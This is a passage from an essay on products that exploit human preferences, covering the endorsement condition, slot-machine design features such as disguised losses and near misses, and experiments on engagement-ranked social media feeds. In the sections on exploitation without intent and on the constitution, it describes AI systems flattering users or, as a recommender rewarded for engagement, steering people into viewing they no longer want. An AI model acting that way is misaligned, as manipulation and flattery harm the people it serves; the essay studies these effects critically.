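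Charismatic teachers and charismatic cranks both hold their students' attention, because charm works whether or not the lesson is true. Only the endorsement condition can separate them. Statistics students who learn that their teacher rehearses the jokes will probably be grateful for the effort, but a crank's students would not be grateful for the charm once they learned that the lessons were false. Applying the definition here therefore requires knowing enough statistics to judge whether the lessons are true, which can't be learned by studying how charm works.

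Praise is the case closest to chatbots. It tracks quality only if the speaker would have said something different about worse work. An editor may call a chapter excellent only when it is, while a chatbot might say the same about any chapter. Nobody can tell the two apart from that one sentence, but showing both a bad chapter would reveal the difference.

The sugar and fat in a dessert taste good whether or not the body needs them. Most people who know this still want the dessert, because they enjoy it and understand its drawbacks, though a person with diabetes might reject it. The ultra-processed meals in Kevin Hall's first trial are harder to defend in this way. People overate without rating the food as more pleasant, so it is unclear what they would be endorsing.

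### Who decides what is good for someone

Defenders of revealed preference can object that choices are the best evidence of what is good for a person. People know their own circumstances better than any researcher does. Regret is easy to express, and people who say they should watch fewer videos may be repeating the socially approved answer. The reflective self is also not always wiser, since it can be anxious or snobbish and may disapprove of harmless leisure. Kleinberg and colleagues assume in their model, rather than show, that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones.

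The objection succeeds against anyone who infers exploitation from heavy use alone. It is weaker as a general rule, because people's choices conflict. Someone who deletes an app on Sunday and reinstalls it on Tuesday has made two choices, and deciding which one reveals their preference requires some standard other than choice. Lehman adds that if every choice reveals what a person truly wants, addiction becomes impossible by definition. It is hard to say that the cocaine users who kept pressing a button they called worthless were choosing what they truly wanted.

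The charge of paternalism is more serious. Calling a taste a quirk suggests that it is a malfunction, and critics have long seen malfunctions in pleasures they don't share, such as romance novels. Lehman warns that a system built to promote well-being might act on mistaken ideas about it, or undermine the person's competence and freedom to choose. The endorsement condition gives some protection because it lets the person concerned decide. But the words "if informed" are open to abuse, because anyone can claim that other people would agree with them if they knew more. The safest course is to give people the facts and some time, and then accept their answer. Even where exploitation exists, it needn't lead to a ban, and Kleinberg and colleagues think a sensible host would still serve some chips.

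### Products that change their judges

A product can also change the preferences by which people judge it. Someone may approve of a feed after a year of using it because it has changed what they care about. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses several ways to decide whether such a change is harmful, and none of them is neutral. If people are compared with their former selves, a news service would be judged harmful for informing its readers. Comparing them with how they would have changed without the service requires choosing what they would have had instead, which could be a random feed, a chronological one, a rival's, or none. People might also have become more extreme without the service.

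Carroll and colleagues see some promise in asking people twice. A company could ask how much time they would like to spend on its service next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. If the two answers agree, that is fairly good evidence of endorsement, but disagreement is harder to interpret, because people who didn't want to learn the piano are sometimes very glad they did. In such cases the earlier and later preferences both have a claim, and the definition doesn't settle which should prevail.

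### Exploitation without intent

The three conditions don't depend on anyone's intent. Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation along four axes: incentives, covertness, harm and intent. The cuckoo chick shows why intent can be left out. Incentives concern whether influencing the receiver raises the system's reward, and a cuckoo that calls faster gets more food. Covertness is the degree to which the receiver is unaware of the influence, and the warblers are wholly unaware. The hosts are harmed because they have lost their brood. For an AI system, intent means acting on something like a plan for how its behaviour will serve its objective. Natural selection has no plan, and the chick doesn't need one.

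The same combination can arise in software. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a recommender rewarded for engagement steers people into a long video series, and they keep watching after they lose interest because they have already put in so many hours. No designer has to plan this, since the search only has to find that long series keep people on the site. Carroll and colleagues stress that designers remain responsible for such results even when they didn't intend them. They also point out that a system has more room for manipulation when it optimizes over many steps, because addiction takes more than one step to develop.

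Exploitation and manipulation overlap but are not the same. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert, since people who know about an influence and accept it have been persuaded rather than manipulated. A smoker may understand cigarettes thoroughly and still smoke twenty a day while wishing to stop. Nothing is hidden from the smoker, but the cigarettes still meet the three conditions for exploitation.

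In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution that describes how its Claude models should behave, which it uses in training and which sets a standard much like the endorsement condition. Under it, Claude should avoid flattery and should not foster engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but someone who has mentioned wanting to become a better programmer may need a different kind of help. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it adds something to their lives and not because they feel compelled.

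The constitution states an aim, and whether training achieves it is an empirical question. To follow it, Claude has to guess what a person would endorse on reflection, and it may have only a few minutes of conversation to go on. A wrong guess could be paternalistic or could indulge a habit the person wants to break. Sometimes a model can ask instead, for example whether the person just wants working code or wants to learn how to write it.

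## Slot machines

Slot machines are the oldest large-scale example of a product that companies have shaped by watching how people respond to it. Casinos tracked how much people bet long before websites tracked clicks. The machines also have fixed odds, so anyone who knows the odds can calculate players' average loss and compare it with how the game feels to play.

### How a modern machine works

A computer chip settles the result of each spin before the reels stop. Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019), in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, describe a random number generator that runs through about 4.3 billion values at roughly a thousand a second. Pressing the button selects the current value, and software translates it into symbols. Three reels of 22 symbols each have 10,648 combinations, so a player might expect the jackpot about once in 10,000 spins, but the software can make it once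 in 20 million, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, an anonymous review of anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll's *Addiction by Design* (2012).

The payback percentage is the share of all money staked that a machine returns in the long run. Suppose it is 90%. Someone who stakes $100 once gets back $90 on average. Most players stake their winnings again, though, and after ten rounds of this only about $35 is left. The average loss per hour is

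spins per hour × stake × (1 − payback)

Experienced video poker players play up to 900 hands an hour, according to Wilson Quarterly's *Game Theory*. At that speed, a player who bets 20 cents a hand on a machine with a 90% payback loses $18 an hour on average. Playing twice as fast would double the hourly loss, even though the odds of each game stay the same.

Psychologists call a reward variable-ratio if it comes after an unpredictable number of responses. Slot machines use a version in which every spin has the same chance of winning, whatever came before. Animals and people rewarded this way tend to keep responding long after the rewards stop, because a run of losses looks like ordinary bad luck. If each spin has a one-in-five chance of winning, ten spins in a row will all lose 11% of the time.

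Older machines paid out on a single line across the reels. Newer ones let people bet on many lines at once, some straight and some zigzag, with a separate stake on each.

### Losses disguised as wins

A player who bets one credit on each of 20 lines and wins 8 credits on one of them has lost 12 credits. But the machine highlights the matching symbols, counts up the 8 credits and plays the winning sounds, as it would for a profit. A spin that pays nothing ends in silence. *Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines* (Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues, 2010) named these partial payouts and measured how common they are. The researchers used a freedom of information request to get the design documents for a game called Lucky Larry's Lobstermania, then analysed all 259 million possible results.

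| Lines played | Real wins | Disguised losses | No payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 0.0% | 94.9% |
| 5 | 11.9% | 6.0% | 82.1% |
| 6 | 8.7% | 10.7% | 80.6% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 18.4% | 67.4% |

Someone who plays 15 lines hears winning sounds on about a third of spins, more than six times as often as someone who plays one line, but loses money on more than half of those spins. A common prize of five credits probably explains the jump between five and six lines, because it covers a five-line stake but not a six-line one.

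Dixon and colleagues had students who hadn't played slot machines in the past year bet $3.75 a spin on a real machine, using money the researchers supplied. They recorded skin conductance, which rises with sweating and is a standard measure of arousal. Among the 40 students they analysed, skin responses to disguised losses and real wins were similar, and both were larger than responses to ordinary losses. But the students' heart rates slowed more after real wins than after disguised losses, and the experiment was too small to establish that the two skin responses were equal.

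Players also misjudge these outcomes. In *Misinterpreting 'winning' in multiline slot machine games*, 47 novices played 200 spins, and those who had more disguised losses gave higher estimates of how often they had won. Sound accounts for part of the error. Stop Predatory Gambling's article *Why You Keep Losing at Slot Machines* (2013) reports that in a later experiment, players who had won 28 times on average estimated 33 wins with the sound off and 36 with it on.

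*Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour* (Scarfe, Stange and Dixon, 2020) found that a slot machine's sounds affect players independently of the payout. In one version of a simulated machine, disguised losses came with a positive sound, and in the other with the same negative sound as ordinary losses. The length of players' pauses before the next spin suggested that they treated disguised losses more like ordinary losses when they heard the negative sound. They also gave lower estimates of their wins, though only in some circumstances.

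### Do near misses keep people playing?

A near miss is a loss that looks almost like a win, such as two cherries and a lemon. A basketball player can learn something useful about the next shot from one that nearly goes in, but a slot machine player learns nothing about the next spin from a near miss, because each spin is independent.

Clark, Lawrence and colleagues (2009), in *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry*, built a simple game with two reels of six pictures. The player or the computer picked a picture on the left reel, and the player won 50 pence if the right reel stopped at the same picture. A near miss was a stop one place away, which happened in a third of the trials, as it would by chance with six equally likely stops. The 40 volunteers found near misses less pleasant than clear misses but said that near misses made them keener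 to continue if they had picked the picture themselves, a case of wanting without liking. In brain scans of another 15 people, near misses produced more activity than clear misses in the ventral striatum and the insula, two areas that also responded to wins.

Palmer, Ferrari and Clark (2024), in *The near-miss effect in online slot machine gambling*, registered their predictions in advance and ran several experiments with a simulated online machine. As in earlier work, near misses made people keener to continue (169 participants). They also made people start the next spin sooner (170) and bet more on it (172). But participants rated near misses as more pleasant than clear misses, the opposite of the earlier result. A repeat with 148 people also found that near misses were rated as more pleasant.

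None of these measures shows that people play for longer. Pisklak and colleagues reviewed the studies that did measure this and found mixed results, with weaknesses in the two most often cited. In one, players who kept seeing near misses after the wins stopped played longer than players who didn't. But during the earlier, winning phase, nine of the 12 near misses came just before a win, so near misses predicted wins in that experiment, which they don't do in a casino. In the other study, people who had seen near misses on 30% of spins made about ten further plays once the wins stopped, compared with six or seven for people who had seen them on 15% or 45%. A few very persistent players could have produced that difference.

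In their own tests, Pisklak and colleagues taught eight pigeons to peck for food on a game with three coloured lights, in which a fifth of pecks won. Then they stopped the food and replaced the wins with either near misses or losses that looked less like a win. The pigeons pecked an average of about 613 times with near misses and 784 times with the other losses. In a second version, also with eight pigeons, the averages were 678 and 574. Chance could explain both differences. A similar test with 178 students who played for small sums also found no reliable difference. Many of the students kept going for more than 100 plays after the wins stopped, losing money they had already earned. At the earlier odds, the chance of 100 losses in a row was about one in five billion.

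Their last experiment counts against the whole method, including their own use of it. Eight more pigeons learned that one of two coloured signals meant food, and they pecked almost only at that one. But once the food stopped, they kept playing for equally long whether this signal appeared on 80% or 20% of trials. If even a clear sign of food doesn't prolong play in such a test, the test may be unable to detect an effect of near misses. The results therefore neither prove nor refute the claim about persistence. Pisklak, quoted in the University of Alberta's *Near misses on slot machines may not encourage continued gambling*, wants others to repeat the work, especially with problem gamblers.

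Scratch cards fit the same pattern. FORRT's *Increased Urge to Gamble Following Near-Miss Outcomes May Drive Purchasing Behaviour*, an entry in an atlas of replications, reports that in 2020 Stange and Dixon found a stronger urge to gamble after near misses but no difference in how many additional cards people bought. A casino could still profit from near misses without longer sessions, since players who bet sooner and stake more, as those in Palmer's study did, lose more per hour.

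### The zone

Schüll spent nearly two decades interviewing hundreds of gambling addicts and game designers. In an article based on that work, Schüll (2013) writes that most of the addicts didn't expect to win big. They played for what some called the zone, a trance in which they lost track of time, money and their surroundings. Mollie, a hotel worker, spent whole paychecks on two-day binges of video poker. She told Schüll, "I'm not playing to win", according to MIT News' *Understanding gambling addiction*. Some players disliked winning because it broke their rhythm. A woman named Sharon spent four days in a casino trying to lose everything she had, went home to sleep, found three nickels in her bedroom and drove back to lose those too.

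Psychologists have since studied this absorption in the laboratory under the name "dark flow". *Contrasting Mind-Wandering, (Dark) Flow, and Affect* compares multi-line with single-line play, and players report being more absorbed in the multi-line games. *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* examines how dark flow relates to depression, because absorption may appeal most to people who want relief from their thoughts. Reports of absorption don't show that the game made anyone play longer, but they suggest that some heavy players get something from the machine besides hope of a jackpot.

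Schüll's addicts are not typical players. In *Could the provision of multiple game themes be a neglected gambling product structural characteristic?*, Newall, Hayes and colleagues (2025) gave 990 people in Britain who had played online slots a £5 bonus to keep or gamble on a simulated slot game. About a quarter didn't spin at all, and half made at most 12 spins. Only ten played all 100 spins and lost the whole bonus. The researchers had excluded anyone at the highest level of gambling risk, so the result describes the people the machines affect least.

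### Which features are supernormal

The sounds and lights that accompany wins are the best candidate for a supernormal stimulus. Players found winning more exciting with them, and most preferred to have them on. The natural stimulus is a gain of money, and *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play* describes experiments in which larger wins produced larger skin responses. If a small win with fanfare excites people more than the same win in silence, the fanfare has raised the response above what the money alone would produce.

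A disguised loss isn't a supernormal stimulus, since it draws about the same response as a real win rather than a stronger one. It copies a natural stimulus, as a bronze-cuckoo chick copies the calls of its hosts' young. But a multi-line game does exaggerate how often the signal comes. A 15-line game may gain by signalling a win on every third spin, much as the common cuckoo chick gains by calling rapidly. To test this, researchers would have to compare the game with one that gives real wins equally often.

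Near misses fail for much the same reason. They resemble a win but excite people less than a win does, and they seem to trigger a habit of learning from near success that is useful in games of skill but not on slot machines. Unpredictable rewards are also common in nature, as in fishing. Speed, high stakes and cards that replace coins mainly raise the amount someone can lose in an hour. They don't necessarily strengthen the response to any single spin, although a fast, unbroken rhythm may help people reach the zone.

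Disguised losses may still exploit people, because their sound makes players respond to a loss as if it were a gain. It is less certain whether players would endorse this effect, because most liked the sound. To find out, researchers would have to tell players that the sound inflates their count of wins and then ask them again.

### How designers found the features

Some features began as engineering. In *Betting on Computers*, the historian Turdean argues that digital slot machines arose as a technical fix for operators' problems with mechanical ones. Disguised losses may have begun as a side effect of multi-line betting. When a player spreads a stake over 20 lines, many single-line prizes are smaller than the total stake, whether or not a designer wants that. Designers did come to understand the effect, and one told Schüll that players have the perception of "winning all the time, when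 you're really not".

Other features came from a theory of what players would believe. A 1984 US patent, quoted in *Slot Machine Addiction Games*, covers software that translates random numbers into symbols and describes the value of making a payoff look more likely than it is. In 1953, B. F. Skinner, the psychologist best known for his work on reward schedules, had suggested that near misses encourage people to keep playing. Designers could later produce near misses on purpose by making winning symbols likely to stop just above or below the line.

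Companies also kept whatever earned more, without knowing why it worked. Selecting designs by their results in this way is much like natural selection. In 2014 the manufacturer Bally released a cabinet with a curved screen. An employee claimed that the same games drew 30–80% more play on it, according to a magazine article reposted by Low (2015). Asked why, he could say only that it looked cool and was very clear. The figure is a manufacturer's claim about a new product and may partly reflect novelty. Portigal's *Slot machine design* quotes a press report that International Game Technology, the largest American supplier, spent $120 million a year and employed more than 800 people to raise what the industry calls time on device.

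Imitation is harder to trace, but designers had plenty of chances to copy each other at trade shows, where one 2005 panel was titled "Build a Better Mousetrap". Imitation can spread a useless feature as easily as a useful one, so near misses being widespread doesn't prove that they work.

This history only partly supports the idea that a search finds exaggerated cues by itself, because people with theories suggested many of the candidates. Which ones survived depended on revenue.

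### Whose money decides

The Victorian Government's *Losses by gambling product and risk status* (2025) estimates that in 2022–23, people with gambling problems made up 0.9% of adults in the Australian state but accounted for 67% of the money lost on gaming machines, or A$2.3 billion, compared with only 5% of losses on lotteries and scratch cards. Since 11% of adults played the machines, people with gambling problems were at most about a twelfth of the players, and they lost on average at least 23 times as much as other players.

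Other estimates are lower. Australia's Productivity Commission put the share of machine spending at around 40% in 2010, according to Pro Bono Australia (2010), and Schüll cites official studies from three countries that range from 30% to 60%. For all forms of gambling together, *Gambling consumption and harm* describes a study in which the 2.8% of people with gambling problems accounted for 18.8% of spending. Many of these figures rely on self-reported losses, which are unreliable. The usual diagnostic questionnaire also asks whether people bet more than they could afford, so heavy losses count towards a diagnosis. Some concentration of spending would therefore appear whatever the machines were like.

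This concentration affects which features a company keeps. Suppose a new feature makes people with gambling problems spend 10% more and everyone else 10% less. With the Victorian shares, the first group adds 6.7% to machine revenue and the second subtracts 3.3%, for a net gain of 3.4%. A company that keeps whatever earns more will keep this feature, although at least eleven players in twelve spend less because of it. Players would reject the feature if each had one vote. A lottery that tried the same feature would gain 0.5% and lose 9.5%, and would drop it. Selecting for revenue therefore favors features that work on a minority only if that minority already supplies most of the money, and each such feature then increases the minority's share.

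The American Gaming Association, the industry's lobby group, replies that addiction lies in people, not machines. Some evidence supports this. Newall and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 40,000 online gamblers in which eight design features explained only 7.7% of the variation in how many bets people made. But a small average effect could still be large for a few people, and a feature that nearly every game shares can't explain differences between games. By contrast, Schüll cites the psychiatrist Robert Breen's finding that regular players of video slots became addicted in about one year, compared with three and a half years for people who played cards or bet on sports. People looking for escape may choose slots in the first place, so this comparison isn't conclusive either.

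Plenty of people play without trouble, and the Productivity Commission's *Gambling* (2010) calls gambling an enjoyable pursuit for many Australians. The share who have problems varies greatly by product. *New GSGB data*, a summary of a British survey by the campaign group Gambling with Lives, reports that 24.5% of people who played online slots scored as problem gamblers, compared with 4.5% of all adults who gambled.

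### Limits on stakes, speed and losses

Britain has gone further than most countries in regulating individual features. Its rules require an online slot spin to last at least 2.5 seconds. They ban winning sounds and images when the return is no more than the stake, and turbo modes that bring the result sooner. In January 2025 the regulator extended both bans to other online casino games, according to the law firm Wiggin. Britain then capped online slot stakes at £5 a spin in April 2025, and at £2 for people aged 18 to 24 in May. The government set these limits to reduce how intensely people at risk lose money, according to the RPC's *Online Slots Stake Limit* (2024), a review of the government's case.

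The online slots market grew after the stake limits were introduced. The Gambling Commission's *Market impact data on gambling behaviour* (2026) reports that between the last three months of 2024 and the same months of 2025, revenue from online slots rose 10% to £788 million and the number of spins rose 7% to 25.7 billion, so players lost slightly more per spin. The number of sessions longer than an hour fell 16%. AlienWP's *UK online gambling yield rises* reports that in the first quarter of 2026, slots revenue was up 12% on the year before and long sessions were down 12%, but the total number of sessions rose 18%. Some people may have split their play into shorter visits, and a couple of operators had changed how they measure a session.

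These totals suggest that the market doesn't depend on false winning sounds and turbo modes. With both banned, online casino revenue grew by 14.8% to £5.7 billion in 2025/26, according to *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn* (Tupikova, 2026). The totals don't show whether the limits helped the people they were meant for, or how fast slots would have grown without them. The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* found that the earlier design rules appeared to have reduced the intensity of play even as slots became more popular.

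Norway limits how much gamblers can lose. *Concentration of gambling spending by product type* (Rossow, Kesaite and colleagues, 2024) examined the 2019 account records of 39,995 customers of the state gambling company. The company's Multix terminals, found in kiosks and pubs, stopped anyone who had lost 2,700 kroner in a month. The heaviest loser on them lost 32,400 kroner over the year, twelve times the monthly limit. The top 1% of Multix players accounted for 5.8% of losses. On the company's online casino game, where the limit was 20,000 kroner a month across all games, the top 1% accounted for 16.3%, and on its online bingo games for 35.8%. A cap automatically reduces concentration by limiting the largest losses, and some people may have moved their spending to another game. But a cap also removes the reward for designing a terminal that gets a few people to lose more than the cap allows.

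Britain's next rules apply to machines in physical venues. From June 2027, new machines in the main regulated category must show players their net position, which makes a disguised loss easier to notice. They must also offer time and loss limits, and they cannot have a turbo feature or a "slam-stop", which lets a player halt the reels early. Machines already in use are exempt, according to *Gambling Commission Sets Limits for New Gaming Machines From June 2027* (Tupikova, 2026).

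## Recommender feeds

Social media companies earn most of their money from advertising, so they gain when people stay longer and come back more often. Good posts turn up unpredictably in a feed, like wins on a slot machine. But a slot machine is the same for every player, while a feed is assembled for each user by software that uses their past reactions to choose what to show next.

### How ranking works

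When someone opens the app, the software gathers candidate posts and predicts how that person will react to each one. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, report that in April 2023 Twitter's software predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. With four kinds of engagement, the formula would be

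score = w₁ · P(click) + w₂ · P(reply) + w₃ · P(share) + w₄ · expected viewing time

where P is a predicted probability and each w is a weight.

In an invented example, a feed ranks two posts, a neighbour's guide to mending a bicycle and an angry attack on a politician. It gives a click a weight of 1, a reply 10, a share 10 and each minute of viewing 0.5. The angry post scores 0.12 for clicks, 0.80 for replies, 0.40 for shares and 0.15 for viewing time, a total of 1.47, and ranks first. If the company sets the weights on replies and shares to zero, the bicycle guide ranks first.

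| Post | Click | Reply | Share | Minutes viewed | Score, original weights | Score, no weight on replies or shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle guide | 10% | 1% | 2% | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Angry attack | 12% | 8% | 4% | 0.3 | 1.47 | 0.27 |

The reader and the posts are the same in both cases. Facebook made a change like this to political posts in 2021, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which summarizes a workshop with people from seven large platforms. Real ranking formulas often have hundreds more terms, including scores for a post's quality.

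The software selects posts with a formula that weights predicted user reactions, and companies search for better weights by measuring how users actually react. They typically test a change on some users for a week or two before launching it. They may also measure the combined effect of a whole year's changes by comparing users who received them with a group who received none.

A ranking formula can only choose among existing posts, but the people who write posts can search for new ones by seeing which do well and making more like them. In 2019 Facebook found that foreigners, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. Their main tactic was to copy posts that had already drawn high engagement. Like natural selection acting on the cuckoo's call, this tactic works without any understanding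 of the audience.

### Do people want what the ranking picks?

In February 2023 Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that each of 806 Twitter users would have seen in the ranked feed, along with the ten newest from accounts they followed. The users then judged all the tweets in random order.

The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely values vary). They made readers 0.27 SD angrier but also 0.12 SD happier. Among political tweets, the ranked ones expressed 0.75 SD more anger.

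When users were asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, they rated the ranked tweets slightly higher than the newest ones overall, by 0.06 SD, but rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 SD lower than the newest political ones. Twitter's own tests had shown that people spend more time on the ranked feed, so engagement and stated preference seem to differ for political tweets but not in general. They differ only in the weaker sense that users would have preferred other tweets.

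Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Some people may endorse this bias, in which case asking them what they want won't remove it. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and the ranking had picked half of them.

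Most people stay with ranked feeds when they have a choice. According to research that Cunningham and colleagues cite, between 1% and 10% of Twitter users opted out of the ranked feed in 2022. Staying is weak evidence that they prefer ranking, because people tend to keep whatever setting they are given. When Meta let users hide like counts on posts, 0.72% did so. When it hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden.

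### Is outrage a supernormal stimulus?

Anger is the most likely supernormal stimulus in a feed. A 2021 analysis of earlier studies, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that each additional moral-emotional word made a tweet 12% more likely to be shared. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts as they approach the limit of what the company allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". If he is right, engagement keeps rising as content becomes more intense, as one would expect of a supernormal stimulus, and people can want content they don't like.

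However, people write angry posts without help from a ranking formula, so picking out the angriest only selects among natural stimuli. The feed as a whole may still be exaggerated, because it can show more outrage in ten minutes than most people would encounter in a week offline. If this concentration of outrage holds people's attention, removing the outrage should make them use the site less.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues experimented with the feeds of 1,256 American users of X. After three days of ordinary use, a browser extension rearranged some participants' feeds for a week. A language model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. In one experiment, the extension moved flagged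 posts far down the feed, so participants saw 91% fewer of them than the control group did. In another, it added more flagged posts.

People who saw fewer hostile posts felt about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt about 2.5 degrees colder. Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while they scrolled, but the researchers found no clear effect on emotions in a survey after the experiment.

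Neither experiment had a statistically clear effect on time spent, visits, shares or likes. Hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate political ones, although political posts overall drew more than other posts. A larger experiment might have found a small effect, but removing nine-tenths of the hostility should have had a large one if hostility were the main thing keeping people on X. The result counts against outrage as a supernormal stimulus for overall use, though outrage may still increase sharing of individual posts.

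### Switching the ranking off and on

In the autumn of 2020, Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a feed with the newest posts first (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). The experiment involved about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school where Guess works. Over three months, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, but the researchers detected no change in political attitudes or in hostility between the parties.

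Users with the time-ordered feed saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political and untrustworthy content on both sites. On Facebook, the share of untrustworthy content rose by 70%. The usual ranking uses quality scores as well as predicted engagement, so switching it off removes both. The experiment therefore shows that ranking as a whole increases use, but not how much of the increase comes from optimizing for engagement.

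*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan et al., 2023) describes a related experiment that cut what 23,377 people saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. None of eight measures of attitudes changed detectably. One reason may be that political news and information make up only a small fraction of what people see on Facebook. Piccardi's experiments, which did find an effect, required volunteers to have some political content in their feeds, and about a third of the posts they saw were political.

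Another possible reason is that the effects of ranking outlast the ranking. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks in 2023 on a randomly assigned feed, either ranked or time-ordered. For people who had been using the time-ordered feed, switching to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 SD and made their opinions on policies and current events more conservative by 0.12 SD. Switching from the ranked feed to the time-ordered one had no clear effect on engagement or opinions.

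The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking was switched off. If this is common, experiments that switch ranking off will miss changes that happened years earlier. But only 24% of participants had been using a chronological feed before the experiment, and they may have been easier to influence than the rest. Switching ranking on or off did not affect well-being or hostility between the parties. A change of opinion is also different from a supernormal response, since people can change their minds after reading ordinary posts.

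Researchers have also tried to improve on the companies' rankings. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. A browser extension changed the feeds of some of the 9,386 participants on their computers but not their phones. One alternative moved compassionate and curious posts up and insults and outrage down, and another added news from 95 credible sources.

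Together, the alternatives reduced hostility between the parties by 0.027 SD. The researchers had planned to test ten outcomes, and at least one of ten independent tests would reach the usual significance threshold by chance about 40% of the time. But the estimates for all five alternatives were in the same direction, and the effect was similar in size to Piccardi's.

The alternative feeds reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. If X's own ranking had already maximized active time, no alternative could have increased it. Either the ranking fell short of the maximum, or the company was pursuing something besides time. Even an optimizer with millions of users and plenty of data can evidently be some way from the extreme.

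Participants rated their experience of the sites slightly worse with the new rankings, by 0.038 SD. Most of the drop came from the ranking that added news and one that showed posts challenging stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans. News can be useful even when it is unpleasant, so lower ratings don't necessarily mean that participants benefited less, but their knowledge of the news did not measurably improve.

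### Time people would rather not spend

Experiments on ranking measure how a feed changes people's use, but not whether people endorse that use. To study this, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, let people limit their own use. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app on their phones that recorded time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

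A randomly chosen group could also set daily time limits for each app. Any change took effect the next day, and in most cases people couldn't override a limit once they reached it. Using the feature was optional and unpaid, yet 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept those limits to the end. The whole group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. It is hard to explain why anyone would give up money to restrict their own choices unless they expected to make choices they didn't want.

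Allcott and colleagues tested for habit by paying some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. Habit therefore makes a lapse in self-control worse, because extra use today makes people want more tomorrow. Using a model that combines both effects, the researchers estimated that people would use the apps 48 minutes less a day, or 31% less, without self-control problems.

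Participants varied widely around this average. In a later brief, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They also caution that people chose to join the experiment, that it took place early in the pandemic, and that the surveys guided participants through setting limits. Short videos have become much more popular since then.

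The 31% is evidence that people don't endorse some of their use, but it doesn't measure the effect of ranking or of any exaggerated cue. A limit on Instagram blocks friends' messages as well as the ranked feed, and a web browser has no feed of its own.

Participants in the experiment who had no limits or payments underestimated their future use by only about 6 minutes a day, or 4%. This is fairly close to the assumption in Kleinberg's model that people know on average what a visit will bring. But knowing about a habit did little to change it. People who learned three weeks in advance that they would be paid to cut down correctly predicted that their habit would weaken, yet they reduced their use beforehand by only 12% as much as a model predicts for people who act on that knowledge.

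### What happens when people stop

If feeds leave people worse off than no feed, stopping should make them feel better. In an experiment by Allcott and others, four weeks without Facebook improved an index of well-being by 0.09 SD. In a more recent one, five additional weeks without Facebook or Instagram improved a similar index by about 0.05 SD. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* combines an experiment during the 2022 French presidential election with earlier ones and also finds an improvement of 0.05 SD. An improvement of that size would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

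The effect is small and may be partly due to expectations, since people know when they have left Facebook and may assume that leaving is good for them. As the title of the French study suggests, leaving also reduces political knowledge. These experiments don't suggest that Facebook makes the typical adult miserable.

In monetary terms, people seem to gain from these platforms overall. In a 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs American users about $20 billion a year. Estimates of the value that people get from a single platform range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year. Someone can therefore spend too long on a site and still be better off with it than without it. A weakness of the value estimates is that they measure what a person would lose by leaving while everyone else stays.

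### A social trap

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied what happens if everyone leaves a platform together. In experiments with real money, college students placed a positive value on TikTok and Instagram by the standard measure. The value became negative once the researchers counted the harm to non-users, such as being left out of their friends' social life. Many active users would have preferred that the platform not exist, and some would have paid to have it removed for everyone.

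Both valuations can be true at once. Suppose a student is 3 points worse off with everyone on TikTok, including her, than she would be if it didn't exist. If she alone quits, she misses the jokes and invitations and is 10 points worse off than if it didn't exist. She would therefore want at least 7 points in compensation for quitting, which the standard measure counts as a benefit of 7. But she would give up as many as 3 points to have TikTok disappear for everyone.

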